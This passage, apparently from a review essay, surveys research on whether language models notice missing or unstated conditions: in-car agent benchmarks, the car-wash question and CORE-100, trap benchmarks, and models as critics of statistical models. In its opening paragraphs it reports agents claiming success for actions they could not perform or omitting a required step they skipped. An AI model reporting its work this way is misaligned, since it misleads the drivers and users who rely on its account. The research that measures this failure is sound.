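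Kirmayr and colleagues also examined a selection of failures by hand. On the tasks with something missing, GPT-4.1 often reported success for actions it couldn't carry out. GPT-5 did this less often, but it more often failed to mention a secondary step it couldn't perform, such as a weather check that the rules required. A driver would find that harder to catch, because the main request appears to have worked. On ambiguous requests, about 90 per cent of GPT-5's failures came from acting too early. In a separate check with five attempts per task, mistakes by the simulated driver were the only cause of failure on 8 of the 90 tasks with something missing.

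Wu and colleagues tried to make agents more consistent without retraining them. A language model compares successful and failed attempts and writes guidelines. The agent then selects the relevant guidelines at each turn. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to defrost a fogged windscreen. A rule required a higher fan setting, but the fan speed control was missing. Without the guidelines, GPT-5.5 turned on the defroster, skipped the fan and reported success. With them, it noticed that the control was missing, left the defroster off and explained why.

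The guidelines raised the overall share of tasks that GPT-5.5 passed on all three attempts from 59.9 to 94.5 per cent, but they had been developed from those same tasks. The CAR-bench competition, whose final evaluation was scheduled for 19 July 2026, is a fairer test because it used 30 tasks that the entrants hadn't seen. The newer GPT-5.6-Sol passed 15 of these on all three attempts without the guidelines and 21 with them. The guidelines therefore helped on new tasks too, but much less than the first result suggests.

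Another entry combined Claude Opus 4.8 with a program that checked each action before the agent could take it. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) reports that, of the ten tasks with something missing, this system passed seven on all three attempts and all ten at least once. Of the ambiguous requests, it passed four on all three attempts and eight at least once. The paper compares the system's overall result with a baseline of 50 per cent, but that figure matches Wu and colleagues' result for GPT-5.6-Sol, so the comparison probably doesn't show how much the checks helped Claude.

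Bouchekir and colleagues have a convincing explanation for the difference between the two kinds of task. A program can check whether a tool exists, whether a piece of information appeared in an earlier result, and whether the agent asked the driver a question. But it can't determine whether the agent should have asked, because nothing in the conversation or the tool descriptions settles that.

### Gaps that leave an outline

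In most of these tests, researchers created the gap, and it is often easy to see. Olivia's problem mentions points for right and wrong answers, so anyone who tries to solve it will notice that the numbers are missing. The gap is even more obvious in the swapped questions, such as one that asks about pencils after a story about cookies, and even DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 84 per cent of those. But an obvious gap doesn't guarantee a good reply. The same model abstained on only 6 per cent of the formulas with undefined variables, where the gap is also very easy to see.

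A problem with a deliberate gap can also be more answerable than its answer key indicates. One of Tong and colleagues' problems defines [n] as the sum of the factors of n, for every positive whole number n, and asks for 11. The factors of 11 add up to 12 and those of 12 add up to 28, so the answer is 28. The altered version defines [n] only for numbers below 10 and still asks for 11. A language model that answers 28 has ignored the limit, but it has also made the only natural guess about what the notation means. For the training data, an automatic filter classified which altered problems were unanswerable. Human experts checked its classifications on a separate sample and found that about one in eighteen of the problems it had accepted as unanswerable could in fact be answered.

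When a researcher removes a number from a public test problem, a language model that saw the original during training may fill it in from memory. The number would then look made up, even though it matches the original.

Real requests are also less tidy than altered maths problems, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge. In their tests, a missing fact usually makes the calculation impossible, so a language model could find many of the gaps by checking that every quantity it needs has a value. The gardener's regression would pass that check because it uses only water and growth, both of which she has recorded.

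## Questions that depend on an unstated everyday condition

The car-wash question gives the goal of washing a car, the distance to the car wash, and the options of walking or driving. It leaves out only the condition that the car has to be at the car wash. A system that checked whether every quantity had a value would find nothing wrong, because nothing in the text marks the omission. This is a small example of the frame problem, since the system has to infer that walking would leave the car where it is.

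### One question, 53 language models and 10,000 people

The question became famous in February 2026. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a Mastodon user called Kévin, who asked four leading language models and posted their answers on 15 February. All four recommended walking.

Four days later Opper, a company that provides access to many language models through one service, published a larger test. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich describes asking each model the question once, with a forced choice between "walk" and "drive" and space to give reasons. Forty-two chose walking. Opper then asked all 53 models ten more times each. Five chose driving every time (Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models), and 33 never did, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 530 answers in this second round, 20 per cent were right.

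Some of the right answers came with reasons unrelated to the need to have the car at the wash. Perplexity's Sonar Pro correctly chose driving in four runs out of ten, but its stated reason was that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic wash might require driving the car in, but still wrongly chose walking.

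Many people had objected that humans would fail too, so Opper had the data company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the same question with the same two options. Driving, the right answer, was chosen by 71.5 per cent of them. GPT-5 did about as well, with seven right answers out of ten, while seven language models did better and 45 did worse. Opper sells tools for making language models more reliable, so it had a reason to publicise their failures, but it also released the data from every run. The human figure is harder to interpret because people had only two buttons and nowhere to explain their choice. The 28.5 per cent who chose walking may include some who clicked carelessly and others who pictured a different situation.

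### How distance competes with the need for the car

A single question can't show whether a system ignores the car or gives it too little weight. Li and colleagues therefore varied the distance. They used seven language models that they could run on their own computers, and measured the probability that each one gave to "walk" and to "drive" as its final answer. The score is

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

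so a positive score favours walking and a negative score favours driving. They calculated it for 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance should decide the matter. For a system that took proper account of the car, the coffee-shop score would fall from positive to negative as the distance grew, and the car-wash score would stay below zero throughout.

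For all seven language models, car-wash scores fell with distance much as coffee-shop scores did, with a correlation of at least 0.80 between the two. Needing the car lowered the score by between 2.0 and 10.1 on average, but distance still had a large effect. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored 8.4 for a coffee shop 10 metres away and 4.9 for a car wash at the same distance. A score of 4.9 still means odds of about 134 to 1 in favour of walking. The model began to favour driving at five kilometres for coffee and at two kilometres for the car wash, so it would have recommended walking to a car wash a kilometre away.

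Only GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving at 100 metres, the distance in Li and colleagues' version of the question. Needing the car lowered its score by 2.5 on average, less than the 2.9 for Qwen3-32B. It got the right answer because it had only a slight preference for walking short distances, with a score of 0.9 for a coffee shop 10 metres away. Its correct answer is therefore poor evidence that it gave more weight to needing the car.

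At long distances, a system can get the answer right without considering the car. In Opper's later poll, *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 8,500 meters*, 44 of the 46 language models that voted chose driving. Amazon's Nova Lite explained that walking so far would be slow and tiring.

An earlier version of Li and colleagues' paper reported that distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence on the answer as the goal of washing the car. They measured this by replacing the words for each and seeing how far the score moved. The revised version shows that the ratio depends heavily on the replacement. For GPT-OSS-20B, it was 14.7 when they changed the distance from 100 metres to 100 kilometres and the goal to buying a coffee, but 1.3 when they replaced the words with blanks. The large effect of such an extreme change in distance isn't surprising. Li and colleagues now treat the ratios only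 as a rough ranking.

When asked how to get a large, heavy purchase home, four of the six language models tested chose the workable option at every distance from 50 metres to 50 kilometres. A condition can therefore determine these models' answers regardless of distance, but the need to bring the car usually didn't.

### Pairs of questions that differ in one fact

Someone who always drives will get the car-wash question right without thinking about it. To tell this habit from an understanding of the condition, a researcher needs a second question in which the condition no longer applies and the right answer is different.

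Li and colleagues' first attempt was the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 questions that included 141 rewrites with the condition removed. In one original question, a person needed a car washed before a road trip. In the rewrite, the person was collecting a gift card from the car wash for a friend's birthday. This made walking the sensible choice, but it also changed the reason for the trip and several other details. On average, the original and rewritten questions differed in length by ten words.

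CORE-100 is a set of 100 question pairs in which a single small edit removes the condition. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which a person can't carry home on foot, with a lamp, which they can. The goal and the two options stay the same. The two versions of each question differ in length by at most two words.

Five people chose an action for each version. Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on each version and the preferred action changed between versions. Two more people checked that the edit had changed only the intended fact. Many of the 141 candidates failed. One relied on the false assumption that household bleach is no use for a swimming pool. The candidate based on HOB's car-wash question also failed, even after a rewrite, possibly because people disagreed about one of the versions or found the wording unnatural.

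The scoring uses two numbers. pA is how often a system chooses the action that the condition calls for, such as driving, when the condition applies. pR is how often it chooses that same action when the condition has been removed. Selectivity is the difference between them:

S = pA − pR

Li and colleagues also report a balanced accuracy, SBA:

SBA = (1 + S) / 2

This is the average of the system's accuracy on the two versions, because pA is its accuracy when the condition applies and 1 − pR is its accuracy when it doesn't.

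Suppose a system always answers "drive" to questions like the one about the couch. Both pA and pR are 1, so S is 0 and SBA is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. A test that used only the couch version would have given this system a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 had a pA of 1.00 and a pR of 0.18, so its selectivity was 0.82 and its SBA about 0.91. It always acted on the condition when it applied, but it also did so in nearly a fifth of its answers when the condition didn't apply.

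Li and colleagues tested ten language models in July 2026, asking each question seven times:

| | pA (condition applies) | pR (condition removed) | Selectivity, S | SBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| People who checked the questions | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | 0.934 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 0.922 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
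| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 0.898 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 | 0.826 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.705 |

Claude Opus 4.6 would be at the top of this table if the test had only the first kind of question. With both kinds, it ranks fourth among the language models, and all ten do worse than they would on the first kind alone.

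Li and colleagues acknowledge that the human selectivity of 0.867 is optimistic, because it comes from the same answers they used to choose which pairs to keep. If people's answers didn't change when the couch became a lamp, that pair was dropped. New people answering the same questions would probably score lower. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead of less than 0.01 therefore doesn't show that it's better than people, and the gap between people and the next few systems may be smaller than it looks.

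### More false alarms than misses

Li and colleagues also recorded each language model's most common answer to each version, which gave 1,000 cases across ten models and 100 pairs. In 720 cases, the answer changed as people's answers did. In 216, the model followed the condition in both versions (a false alarm), and in 62 it ignored the condition in both (a miss). On this test, the models acted on conditions that didn't apply more often than they overlooked conditions that did, although the car-wash question made these systems famous for overlooking conditions.

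The two errors aren't equally serious. Someone who drives a lamp home when they could have carried it wastes a little petrol, while someone who walks to a car wash has to go back for the car. SBA weights both errors equally, so it fairly measures whether a system distinguishes the two situations, but not how much trouble its advice would cause.

The errors were concentrated in conditions that required something to be present at the destination, like the car at the car wash. Sixteen pairs had a condition of this kind. The other pairs depended on whether the means could do the job, whether a precondition was broken, whether a business offered the service, or whether the timing or order of steps worked. When the condition applied, the ten language models took it into account 73 per cent of the time if it was about presence, compared with 92 to 100 per cent for the other four kinds. GPT-5.4 made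 no errors on the other four but got only 47 per cent of the presence questions right, and Llama 4 Scout got 28 per cent. When Li and colleagues asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models recommended driving only 46 per cent of the time on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every presence question right, so not every system has this difficulty. Its cause is unclear because the study recorded only which option each system chose. One possibility is that mentioning a couch or a flat tyre hints at the problem it causes, while mentioning a car that needs washing gives no hint about how to get to the car wash.

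Most of the systems could use the condition once they had it. When Li and colleagues added a clause stating the condition without recommending an action, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80 to 97 per cent and GPT-5.4's from 92 to 97. A clause of the same length and form that didn't state the condition made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the information, not the extra words. The seaweed farmers responded similarly when a table of results showed them that pod size mattered.

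### Prompts and graders that don't tell the two errors apart

If a system can use a condition but doesn't identify it on its own, telling it to list the conditions first seems a natural remedy. Li and colleagues tried three such prompts on four language models, asking them to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into the steps or resources it required.

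Breaking down the goal with DeepSeek-R1 raised selectivity by 0.04, the only improvement among the twelve combinations that remained statistically significant after correction for twelve tests. Six of the twelve estimates were negative. Listing conditions raised GPT-5.4's false alarms by about five percentage points and barely changed its misses, although it was still missing 8 per cent of the conditions that applied. Its lists apparently sometimes left out the condition that mattered.

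Another prompt told the systems to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was unavailable, and to consider whether their answer would still work. Li and colleagues analysed this prompt separately because it nearly reveals what the test measures. DeepSeek-R1 performed much worse with it. False alarms rose by 31 percentage points and selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Accuracy on questions where the condition applied hardly changed, so testing only those questions would have missed the decline.

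Listing conditions had looked much more promising on HOB. The share of the 500 questions that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly in all ten attempts rose from 51.2 to 57.8 per cent. But its score on questions where the condition applied, which the prompt was meant to improve, fell from 66.9 to 57.0 per cent, and the overall gain came from questions where the condition had been removed. GPT-5.4, however, improved by more than ten percentage points on both kinds of question. Li and colleagues can't say why results on the two benchmarks disagree, because the benchmarks differ in how the pairs were made, the format of the answers and the scoring.

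Structured prompts have also greatly improved answers to the car-wash question. But the right answer is always "drive", so a higher score could come from noticing that the car has to be at the car wash or from recommending driving more often.

The same confusion can affect grading. Researchers often use a language model to mark answers and give it a note on what each question tests. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark 480 CORE-100 replies twice, first with only the question, the correct answer and the reply, and then with a note about the condition added, such as "drive-through requires a vehicle". Without the note, its marks matched the automatic scoring every time. With the note, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in the versions where the condition didn't apply. A benchmark graded this way would penalise systems for getting those questions right.

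### Larger collections of traps

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues tested 12 language models on 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out as described. Examples include carrying water with a slotted spoon and filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The requests also contain numbers that invite a calculation. To pass, a model has to point out the impossibility without going on to supply a plan.

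Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 54.8 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5 per cent of the time and MiniMax-M2.7 only 8.8 per cent. These figures don't show how often ordinary users would meet such failures, because Wu and colleagues kept requests that a strong language model had already failed. When the model spotted a trap, they rewrote the request to make the trap less obvious. They say they designed the test to expose weaknesses.

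The study is more useful for separating noticing a problem from acting on it. GLM-5.1 failed to raise the problem in 28.6 per cent of its replies, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 31.1 per cent. But GLM-5.1 recognised the problem and went along with the request anyway in 44.0 per cent of its replies, compared with 13.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. The two systems were about equally good at noticing, and most of the difference in their scores came from how often they went along with the request after recognising the problem.

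Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2 per cent of the time after recognising a trap, but this figure excludes replies in which it identified the trap straight away and refused. As a share of all replies in which the model recognised the trap, compliance was about 62 per cent, which is still high. Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the reason. Wu and colleagues took cases in which four of the language models had recognised a trap but complied, and asked them about the relevant fact on its own. More than 90 per cent of the new replies were right.

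They also found that telling a model to check first whether a task was feasible substantially raised the pass rate of both language models they tried. However, all 1,145 requests contain a trap, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often models object when there is no trap. The instruction may have helped the models find traps or simply made them object more. DeepSeek-R1's results on CORE-100 show that a prompt can make a model object more without helping it find traps.

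*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) covers a wider range of mistakes, with 100 questions in 20 categories. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning got 80.3 per cent right and GPT-4o got 39.7 per cent. The category that includes the car-wash type of question was one of the two hardest, with an average score of 40 per cent. One of its questions is whether to walk or drive to an agency across the street to return a rental car. Tang tested two systems with and without extended reasoning, which raised each system's overall score by only about three percentage points and lowered their scores in some categories.

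BrainBench doesn't measure false alarms either, because it has no matching questions in which the obvious answer is right. It also has no formal human baseline, which matters because some of its answers are debatable. Tang asks whether someone whose boat needs repair should walk or sail to a dock 100 metres away. The listed answer is to sail, although the boat may not be fit to sail. Another question asks whether to search online for help or call the provider when the internet connection is down. The listed answer is to call, but many people would search using their phone's mobile data. All eight language models failed three of the questions in every attempt. Tang takes this as evidence of shared blind spots, but without human answers for comparison, poor questions could equally be the cause.

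### Whether such questions are unfair

When the car-wash question spread, some people blamed the question. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* quotes one who called it a "stupid and unclear example". IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky sees such challenges as tests of whether a system can work out what a user means, and questions what people hope to achieve by trying to trip it up.

The complaint has a reasonable argument behind it. Someone who asks whether to walk or drive usually implies that either would work. A listener who trusts the speaker, as McCarthy's readers trust his river-crossing puzzle, may look for a situation in which walking makes sense, such as the car already being at the car wash or the speaker wanting to check the queue. On this view, "walk" is a cooperative answer to an odd question.

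The paired results count against this as a general explanation. The couch and lamp questions offer the same two options, so they imply equally strongly that both would work, yet people changed their answers when the item changed. If the language models had been trusting the speaker too much, they should mostly have chosen the easy option in both versions and missed the condition, but false alarms outnumbered misses by more than three to one. The convention also applies equally to a service that a business doesn't offer and to a missing car, but the systems accounted for almost every condition about services.

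The complaint applies more strongly to the car-wash question itself. More than a quarter of the people in Rapidata's survey chose walking, and the version that Li and colleagues rewrote for CORE-100 didn't pass their checks. Their other questions aren't entirely natural either. In the three rounds of checking, people rated the versions with the condition removed between 3.3 and 3.6 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with about 4 for the versions where it applied. An odd question can make a reader suspect a trick. A language model whose training data included the car-wash question might also have learned that questions about short distances contain a catch. It would then produce false alarms, avoiding the easy option even when nothing is wrong with it, without reasoning about the particular case.

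Some people suggested that a language model should ask what the user means. Chris Hay, also at IBM, thought that this "would get annoying really quickly". For the car-wash question, a better option is to answer "Drive, unless the car is already there", which covers both the likely question and the unlikely one and makes the condition explicit. CORE-100's forced choice doesn't allow this answer.

### Newer systems

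By the time of IBM's article, Danilevsky thought the car-wash question no longer worked as a test, because language models had learned the answer from public discussion. That was not true of language models in general. In a later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters*, 28 of the 44 models that answered still chose walking, though the 44 included older models such as Llama 3.3 70B. In another Opper poll, the more recent Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast both correctly chose driving and explained that walking would leave the car behind. Their answers can't show whether they worked out the condition or remembered it.

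Newer systems have also caught up with people on a broader test. SimpleBench has more than 200 questions on everyday reasoning, including trick questions, and nine people averaged 83.7 per cent on it. Its website used to say that this was higher than any language model's score, including Claude Fable's 81.9 per cent, but the team has now crossed that statement out.

In November 2026 Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether language models can get easy questions right every time. They started from mistakes that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions that at least one of five recent models got wrong at least once in four attempts. The final set has 544 questions, in groups of four closely related variants. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single attempt,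 but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right across repeated attempts and variants. Some of that drop is expected, since a system that is right 97 per cent of the time will get all four of four independent questions right only 89 per cent of the time. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4 per cent.

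These scores are far above those of the language models that Opper tested in February, but the exam mostly tests abilities other than noticing unstated conditions. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, in tasks such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. Only 16 of the 544 questions come under commonsense and physical reasoning. The groups of variants test for consistency and don't compare the same situation with and without an unstated condition. A system could therefore do very well on this exam and still miss an unstated condition like the one in the lamp example.

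## Language models as critics of statistical models

Readers of the car-wash question have only its text to work from. A statistician who suspects that a model leaves something out can also compare the model's predictions with data, and researchers have built AI systems that do the same.

### Box's loop and the posterior predictive check

Statisticians rarely get a model right the first time, so they build one, fit it to data, look for what it gets wrong and revise it. They call this cycle Box's loop, after George Box. In the third step, criticism, they have to notice any relevant factor the model leaves out.

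The posterior predictive check is a common tool for that step. The statistician simulates many datasets using parameter values that are plausible given the real data, then computes a chosen number, the test statistic, for each one. If the statistic for the real data is far outside the simulated range, the model has failed to capture the feature that the statistic measures.

Suppose a library has 200 members, who borrow two books a month on average. A Poisson model, the simplest model for counts, assumes that they all borrow at the same underlying rate. It gives each member a probability of e⁻², or 13.5 per cent, of borrowing nothing in a month, so it predicts about 27 members with no loans. In nearly all datasets simulated from the model, the number would be between 16 and 38. If 70 members borrowed nothing, the model is missing something.

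The statistic has to suit the problem. Checking the average would find nothing wrong here, because the fitted model reproduces the average of two. Counting the zeros reveals a problem but doesn't identify its cause. The 70 zeros could arise because 62 members have moved away and the other 138 borrow 2.9 books each on average, or because everyone is active but some people read far more than others. The variance of the counts would help to distinguish these explanations, since it would be about 3.8 in the first case and, under a common model of varying readers, about 6.4 in the second.

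### Testing a language model's criticisms

Li, Fox and Goodman (2024), in *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, used language models to build and criticize statistical models. One language model wrote the statistical models as computer programs. Another read the programs, their scores and a summary of their predictions, then wrote advice for the next round. The resulting models performed as well as ones written by human experts, but no step tested whether the criticisms were true.

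Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024) added that step in *CriticAL*. Their system gives GPT-4 Turbo the dataset's description, its column names and the statistical model's code, but not the data. The language model writes test statistics that might expose a weakness, each as a short Python function. A program then computes every statistic for the real data and for datasets simulated from the fitted model. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets in which the statistic is at least as large as in the real one.

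When many statistics are tested, some will look extreme by chance. If 24 independent statistics each have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71 per cent. CriticAL therefore uses a Bonferroni correction, which in effect divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of statistics, giving a threshold of about 0.2 per cent for each of the 24. A language model then explains the significant results in plain words for whoever will revise the model.

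In their first experiment, Li and colleagues generated data on radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. The radon level depended on uranium and on whether the reading came from the basement or the first floor, but they deliberately gave CriticAL a model that used only uranium. The dataset also included county and soil, which had no effect. CriticAL produced 20 criticisms, and five passed the test at a threshold of 1 per cent. In four of these, it correctly pointed to the missing floor variable. In the fifth, it correctly stated that the model got the range of radon values wrong, but didn't explain why.

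A second critic saw the data and the statistical model's predictions and wrote 20 criticisms that nobody tested. They were mostly generic suggestions for expanding the model that didn't specify what was missing, so the language model revising it often added every available column, including the two useless ones. CriticAL's fifth criticism also led the reviser to add columns indiscriminately.

The missing factor, floor, was fairly easy to name because the prompt listed it as a column. The language model had to pick it out from a few candidates, whereas the baker in the earlier example had to think of temperature unaided.

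In another experiment, Li and colleagues measured how often CriticAL missed real defects and how often it raised false alarms. They paired simulated data either with the model that had produced them or with one that lacked some feature, such as a Poisson model for counts that vary more than it allows. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold. At any given false-alarm rate, CriticAL found more of the real defects than checks of the mean and variance did. False alarms were rare mostly because of the significance test, which would limit them even if the statistics were badly chosen. The language model chose informative statistics. For data with unusually many extreme values, for example, it proposed kurtosis, which measures the tendency to produce such values.

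Li and colleagues also applied the system to 36 pairs of real datasets and models written by experts. It often computed a statistic for a single group, such as the spread of radon readings in basements, and found misfits that did not show in the overall spread. A language model then used the criticisms to revise the experts' models, and the revised version predicted clearly better than the original on 82 per cent of the datasets.

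Some of that improvement may have needed no data. Li and colleagues compared CriticAL with a critic that was given only the statistical model's code. CriticAL led to the clearly better model on 53 per cent of the datasets and the other critic on 29 per cent, so knowing how such models usually fail is sometimes enough. On a dataset about mesquite plants, CriticAL also missed that the model predicted negative values for a quantity that was never negative, which would have been obvious from the numbers. GPT-4 Turbo had no access to the data or the predictions, and its criticisms were little help.

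### The critic in an automated laboratory

These systems used language models that are now old. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) adapts CriticAL's critic for Auto-Psych, which develops theories of human thinking and runs its own experiments on people recruited online. Auto-Psych uses Claude Opus 5.5 for some topics and Gemini 3.8 Flash for another.

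In each round, the critic writes eight statistics for the best theory so far. Other agents see the ones with p-values of 0.05 or less and propose six new theories. The procedure doesn't correct for multiple tests, so if the eight statistics were independent, even a correct theory would receive at least one false criticism 34 per cent of the time. But Auto-Psych then scores every new theory on how well it predicts answers it wasn't fitted to, so a false criticism is more likely to waste a round than to replace the best theory with a worse one.

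One subject was how random people think a series of coin flips looks. Auto-Psych started with four theories from the literature, and each of three separate runs found a theory that predicted people's answers much better. The best of these accounted for differences in how strongly people count a long streak of heads or tails against a sequence, which the starting theories had missed. Nobody had planted this omission, so it's better evidence than the radon example that such a loop can find a factor that researchers left out.

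A second subject was how listeners work out which object a speaker means. Prystawski and colleagues tested the best theory from each of three runs on 1,108 new people. Two beat the best starting theory, but the third didn't do significantly better (p = 0.37).

Auto-Psych also added factors that made no difference. Its best theory of how listeners choose an object included a term for whether a picture was in colour, although none of the pictures was monochrome. Removing this and four other parts hardly changed the theory's fit. But the winning theories generally needed much of their added complexity to predict well. These results are for the whole loop, so they don't show how much the critic contributed.

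### Naming confounders that nobody measured

A posterior predictive check uses only the variables in the dataset. A critic needs to know the subject to name a confounder that nobody recorded, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about most subjects.

The most direct comparison with experts, now two years old, is *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?* (Huntington-Klein and Murray, 2024). It used the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of treatments for men who had survived a heart attack. In the placebo group, death rates differed by 13.1 percentage points between men who took their pills reliably and men who didn't. The placebo itself is unlikely to explain this gap, so it must come largely from other differences between the men. Later researchers reduced the gap to 2.5 points by choosing confounders more carefully and using better methods.

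Huntington-Klein and Murray asked GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 172 variables, one at a time, and compared the answers with the experts' choices. In this comparison, recall is the share of the experts' confounders that the language model also calls confounders, and precision is the share of the model's confounders that the experts also call confounders.

In one of the better set-ups, Claude recognised 80 to 86 per cent of the confounders the experts had selected, but also accepted 65 to 74 per cent of the variables they had rejected. On a list with equal numbers of selected and rejected variables, its precision would be about 54 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for calling everything a confounder. Changing the order of the multiple-choice options also changed the classification of 37 per cent of the variables for Claude and 66 per cent for GPT-4o.

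Newer studies are more encouraging, but they give less information about precision. *SurroPilot* (Li and Wei, 2026) reports that the latest language models reliably recover the variables that experts would adjust for in an HIV drug trial, though the language models were choosing from columns already in the dataset. *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering* (Zhang, Heckmann and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 46 expert plans for studies of medicines in everyday use. For the plans from a European catalogue, GPT-4o's answers had a median relevance score of 4 out of 5 on eight of nine design questions. One of the nine questions asked which variables to adjust for. GPT-4o also assigned these scores, and a score of 4 doesn't show how many confounders a list missed or how many variables it wrongly included.

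Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, came closer to the real task. They described four published studies to four language models, including Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked for three unmeasured confounders in each. They found the suggestions plausible, but had no expert list to compare them with, so they could not measure precision or recall. Models asked for three confounders will also usually name three, even when a study has left out nothing important.

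Xiang and colleagues also asked how likely it was that an unmeasured confounder explained each result. A sensible answer depends on the E-value, which serves a similar purpose to the robustness value. It is the smallest risk ratio that a confounder would need with both the exposure and the outcome to explain the result away. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1,

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

In the study of industrial pollutants and high blood pressure, the RR was 2.41, so the E-value was 4.25. For the weakest results, the E-value was only about 1.3. DeepSeek V3 answered "possibly" for all 11 results, so its answers didn't help identify which ones to doubt. The other three language models generally gave more skeptical answers for results with low E-values.

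Some systems let the language model decide when its list of confounders is complete. *LLM-based Agents for Automated Confounder Discovery and Subgroup Analysis in Causal Inference* (2025) describes an agent that looks for confounders in the records of heart patients and stops when it reports that it can't find any more. This saves doctors' time, but the agent will give the same report whether it has found every confounder or overlooked some.

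Experts' lists are also an imperfect standard. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* examined 72 published causal diagrams, which researchers draw to decide what to adjust for. Researchers reported help from experts in the subject for only 11 of them. In 39 cases, the researchers adjusted for different variables from those their diagram indicated, often because they lacked the data. A language model that disagrees with a published list may therefore be right.

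### Remembered answers

A language model can also match an expert's answer because that answer was in its training data. The Coronary Drug Project example has this problem, since GPT-4o and Claude could both describe published work on the project's confounders.

In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) tested for memorisation in a related task, where a language model draws the arrows between given variables. Many studies of this task use the same few standard diagrams. Given only the name of one of them, Alarm, the model listed all its variables, which it could hardly have done by reasoning. Given the name and variables of Asia, a small standard diagram, it also reproduced every arrow. This is weaker evidence of memorisation, because someone who knew the subject might work out many of the arrows.

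Srivastava and colleagues then collected four diagrams that experts had drawn up after the language models' training data ended. They tested a language model alone, and also combined its answers with a statistical method that looks for arrows in data:

| Arrows found in new diagrams | Precision, language model alone | Recall, language model alone | Precision, combined with data | Recall, combined with data |
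|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 and the lungs | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Swedish bus delays | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Covid-19 complications | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

On the first diagram, most of the arrows the language model drew were correct, but it missed more than half of those it should have drawn. Adding data raised recall on all four diagrams but lowered precision on the first two, partly because the combined method kept every link the language model had proposed, even when there was evidence against it in the data. CriticAL, by contrast, uses data to decide whether to reject a proposal.

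Srivastava and colleagues summarise accuracy with F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect answer. The same language-model method scored 0.93 on Asia but only 0.56 on the Alzheimer's diagram. Memorisation probably explains part of this difference, but the Alzheimer's diagram is also harder. Five experts disagreed substantially about it, and the final version includes every arrow that at least two of them supported. Scoring each expert against the final version would show how well a knowledgeable person does.

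An answer can be useful even if it is remembered. Someone who attributes the link between sugar and polio to summer weather, for example, may well have read about it. Srivastava and colleagues accept that remembered facts could save scientists time. But success on a well-known example is weak evidence of how well a language model will do on a new study, where nobody has yet published the missing factor.

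A fair test of whether a language model can name omitted factors would therefore use studies and expert lists published after its training data ended. The language model would see which variables the researchers had measured and have to name the missing ones without a list of candidates. Several experts would do the same task separately to provide a human baseline. Some of the studies should have no serious omissions in the experts' judgment, so that the test can count false alarms. Some prompts should ask only for an analysis, without mentioning confounders.

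### Criticism that no statistic can support

CriticAL's filter would not help the gardener, because her records contain no sign of the missing sunlight. If the language model suggested sunlight as a missing factor, the filter would discard the idea along with the unfounded criticisms. A critic for data like hers would need to separately report suggestions that the data can't test, with the measurement or experiment that could settle each one.

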